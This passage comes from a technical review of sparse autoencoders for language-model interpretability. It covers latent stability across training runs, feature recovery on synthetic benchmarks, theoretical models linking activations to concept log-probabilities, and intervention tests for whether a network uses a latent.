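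Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent recurred. They compared only decoder columns, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The next table gives the shares of stable latents (those that recurred in at least 95% of runs) and unstable latents (at most 5%) for autoencoders with 16,384 latents.

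| Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Explanations of the unstable latents more often mentioned substrings, capital letters or punctuation.

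The individual columns of unstable latents differed between runs, but they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run picks a different set of directions within the same region. They tested this on synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. This difference is expected, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition of the uniqueness theorem. In GPT-2, however, the effective dimension of the shared subspaces is about 60% of the layer's, and agreement on such large subspaces is much weaker evidence than agreement on a direction.

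Consistency can probably improve. In both studies, longer training increased agreement between runs, although about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the columns from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained them briefly. The resulting autoencoder had more stable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, so recurrence also depends on what the network has learned.

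But runs can agree on a wrong dictionary. If the loss is lower for the wrong columns, as it is for nested concepts, better training will reproduce the mistake in every run. The stability of L1 autoencoders is therefore not evidence that they find the network's features more reliably than TopK autoencoders do.

### Tests with known features

Synthetic activations let researchers check the columns directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

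When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last also train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any column of the BatchTopK dictionary.

Random columns could explain as much. If all 3,200 columns were random and unrelated to the features, the 20 most closely aligned with a given activation would have an average squared cosine of about 0.075 with it. With the best weights, those 20 would together explain about two thirds of the activation's squared length.

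TopK's success also means that the prior did not cause the failures. The synthetic features switch on independently, which fits the BatchTopK prior almost exactly but not the TopK prior. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter constraint leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

With unequal feature frequencies, which are more realistic, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other methods recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

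*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlations and parent-child relations between features. No method recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched them best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time from what the previous ones leave unexplained, improved the reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, but did not learn the features themselves. Closing the amortisation gap can therefore lower the reconstruction error without improving the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic model to check whether benchmark scores increase as recovery of the known features improves.

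The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders with restricted training as a baseline. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept every decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines performed almost as well as fully trained autoencoders.

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
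|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Scores like these cannot show that an autoencoder has found the network's features, but they don't prove that trained columns are arbitrary either, because the baselines can still learn a great deal. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its initial direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction, and the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active while the decoder is frozen.

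### What a latent could refer to

Synthetic activations have true latents because we generate them from randomly drawn codes. We also know the true process that generates a language model's activations. We draw a text from the corpus and run the network on it, without drawing a code from a prior or adding Gaussian noise. The activation is a deterministic function of the text, and so is the part of it that a dictionary leaves unexplained. A "latent cause" of the activation therefore cannot be a hidden random draw.

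A latent z could be a property of the text, such as being in French. The posterior probability p(z|x) then measures how well the activation x reveals that property, and people can check it against labelled texts. But an activation can reveal a property that the network never uses.

A latent could also stand for a variable that the network computes and uses. Such a variable is a function of the activation, so anyone who knows the function can calculate its value exactly. A posterior probability of 0.6 would then describe the researcher's ignorance of the function, not uncertainty in the network's computation.

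A more modest view is that latents are a convenient way to describe activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend using autoencoders to discover concepts that researchers had not thought to look for, such as those that predict which headlines people click on. Dictionaries trained from different seeds can disagree and still be useful for this, so their disagreement is not an objection to the modest view. But on this view, the probability that a latent is active has meaning only within the chosen model.

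### Concepts behind the text

Another approach puts the latent variables behind the text and derives the activations from them. In the model of Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a configuration c of discrete concepts generates both a context s and the next token y:

p(s, y) = Σ_c p(s|c) p(y|c) p(c)

The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but the context and the next token are independent given the concepts. Any detail of the context that helps predict the next token therefore has to count as a concept, even a name that is about to be repeated.

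The network predicts tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(xᵀg(y)), where x is its final-layer activation and g(y) is a vector of output weights for token y. Liu and colleagues assume that these probabilities are correct. For every c, Bayes' rule then gives

log p(y|s) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|s) − log p(c|y, s)

Now average both sides over c drawn from p(c|y), and subtract the same expression for a reference token y₀. The left-hand side becomes xᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). With d tokens whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, one can solve for x:

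x = A · [log p(c|s)] + b − remainder

The brackets contain one entry for each configuration of concepts, and the matrix A depends on the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀). According to the theorem, the remainder vanishes in the limit where text determines the concepts and swapping one chosen token for another hardly changes the concepts' probabilities. The activation is then a linear function of log-probabilities of concepts.

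A small example suggests that this limit is less informative than it seems. Suppose one concept is present half the time and there are two possible next tokens, y₀ and y₁. The probability of y₁ is 0.9 if the concept is present and 0.1 if it is absent. A one-dimensional activation equal to log p(y₁|s) − log p(y₀|s) gives the correct predictions. Without the remainder, the formula gives 0.8 times the log-odds of the concept.

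| Probability of the concept given the text | Activation | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The formula works well while the concept is uncertain but fails as the text becomes decisive, because the next-token probabilities stop changing. Making the tokens less informative, as the theorem requires, shrinks both the error and the variation in the activation. With token probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the activations in the last three rows are 0.032, 0.039 and 0.040, while the formula gives 0.044, 0.092 and 0.138. The error is small in absolute terms but larger than the differences in activation the formula is meant to explain.

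*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a version with separate log-probabilities for each concept, under similar assumptions. For 27 yes-or-no concepts, this reduces the number of log-probabilities from 134 million to 54. The method then tries to recover these log-probabilities from activations without labels. Many decompositions again reproduce the same activations, and the method again relies on sparsity to choose among them.

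The latents here are log-probabilities, so a value of zero means that the concept is certainly present. To encourage sparsity, the method therefore penalises a smooth approximation to the exponential of each latent instead of the latent itself. It also drops the ReLU from the encoder.

Both papers compare latents with classifiers trained on pairs of texts that differ in one of 27 concepts. In the 2025 tests, the best-matching latents of four types of sparse autoencoder had average correlations below 0.8 with the classifiers' estimates. In the 2026 tests, the best version of concept component analysis reached about 0.70 to 0.80, and sparse autoencoders about 0.60 to 0.70. Liu and colleagues chose the versions to compare partly by their results on the same concepts, which may have raised these correlations. Concept component analysis also differs from the autoencoders in its normalisation,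 so the gain may not come from the theory. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, its advantage was not statistically significant.

### Why use by the network requires intervention

These models connect activations to properties of text, but, like any density over activations, they cannot establish that later layers use a given latent. The distribution p(x) at a layer depends only on the texts and on the computation up to that layer. If someone changed the later layers to ignore one direction, p(x) would be the same, and so would every dictionary fitted to it.

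Testing whether the network uses a latent requires changing the latent and observing the network's output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding W(z′ − z) to the original activation, where z is the original code and z′ is the edited one. This preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

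A successful edit can still be misleading, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain with a counterexample by Makelov and others. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on a concept, but later layers use only the second coordinate, which is always 0. A researcher replaces the component of (1, 0) along (1, 1) with that of (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1), so the output changes, even though the first coordinate never affects the output in the unedited network.

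A density would help here by giving (0, −1) a very low probability, which would show that the edit had produced an unnatural activation. The reverse error is also possible, because deleting a feature that the network uses may have no visible effect if the network computes the same thing in two ways.

### What a probabilistic claim about a feature would report

Once a researcher has specified what a latent refers to, a probabilistic claim about it needs three quantities. The first two are the probability that the feature is present and the uncertainty of its strength. In the earlier spike-and-slab example (π = 1/256, β = 1, σ = 0.1), if the feature's column has unit length and is perpendicular to the others, and the activation's component along it is 0.40, the feature is present with probability 0.66. Its strength, if it is present, has mean 0.39 and standard deviation 0.10.

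The third quantity is uncertainty about the direction, which can matter more than the other two but is left out of the posterior for a fixed dictionary. If the feature has strength 0.40 but the dictionary's column is 45° off, the component along the column is about 0.28, and the calculated probability falls to 0.04.

Limited data would contribute little to this uncertainty. In 2,048 dimensions with the same noise, and with exponential strengths that average 1, 10,000 known occurrences of a feature would be enough to locate its direction to within about 2°. When a latent fails to recur in another run, that run's dictionary has no column within about 45° of the latent's column. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from there being many different solutions, and an error bar calculated around one trained dictionary would not include that part.

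Training the model repeatedly reveals some of these solutions. However, the fraction of runs that contain a column is not the posterior probability that the column is right, because that fraction also depends on how the optimiser searches. When features share a plane, the data may determine only the plane, and a report should then give the plane instead of a direction.
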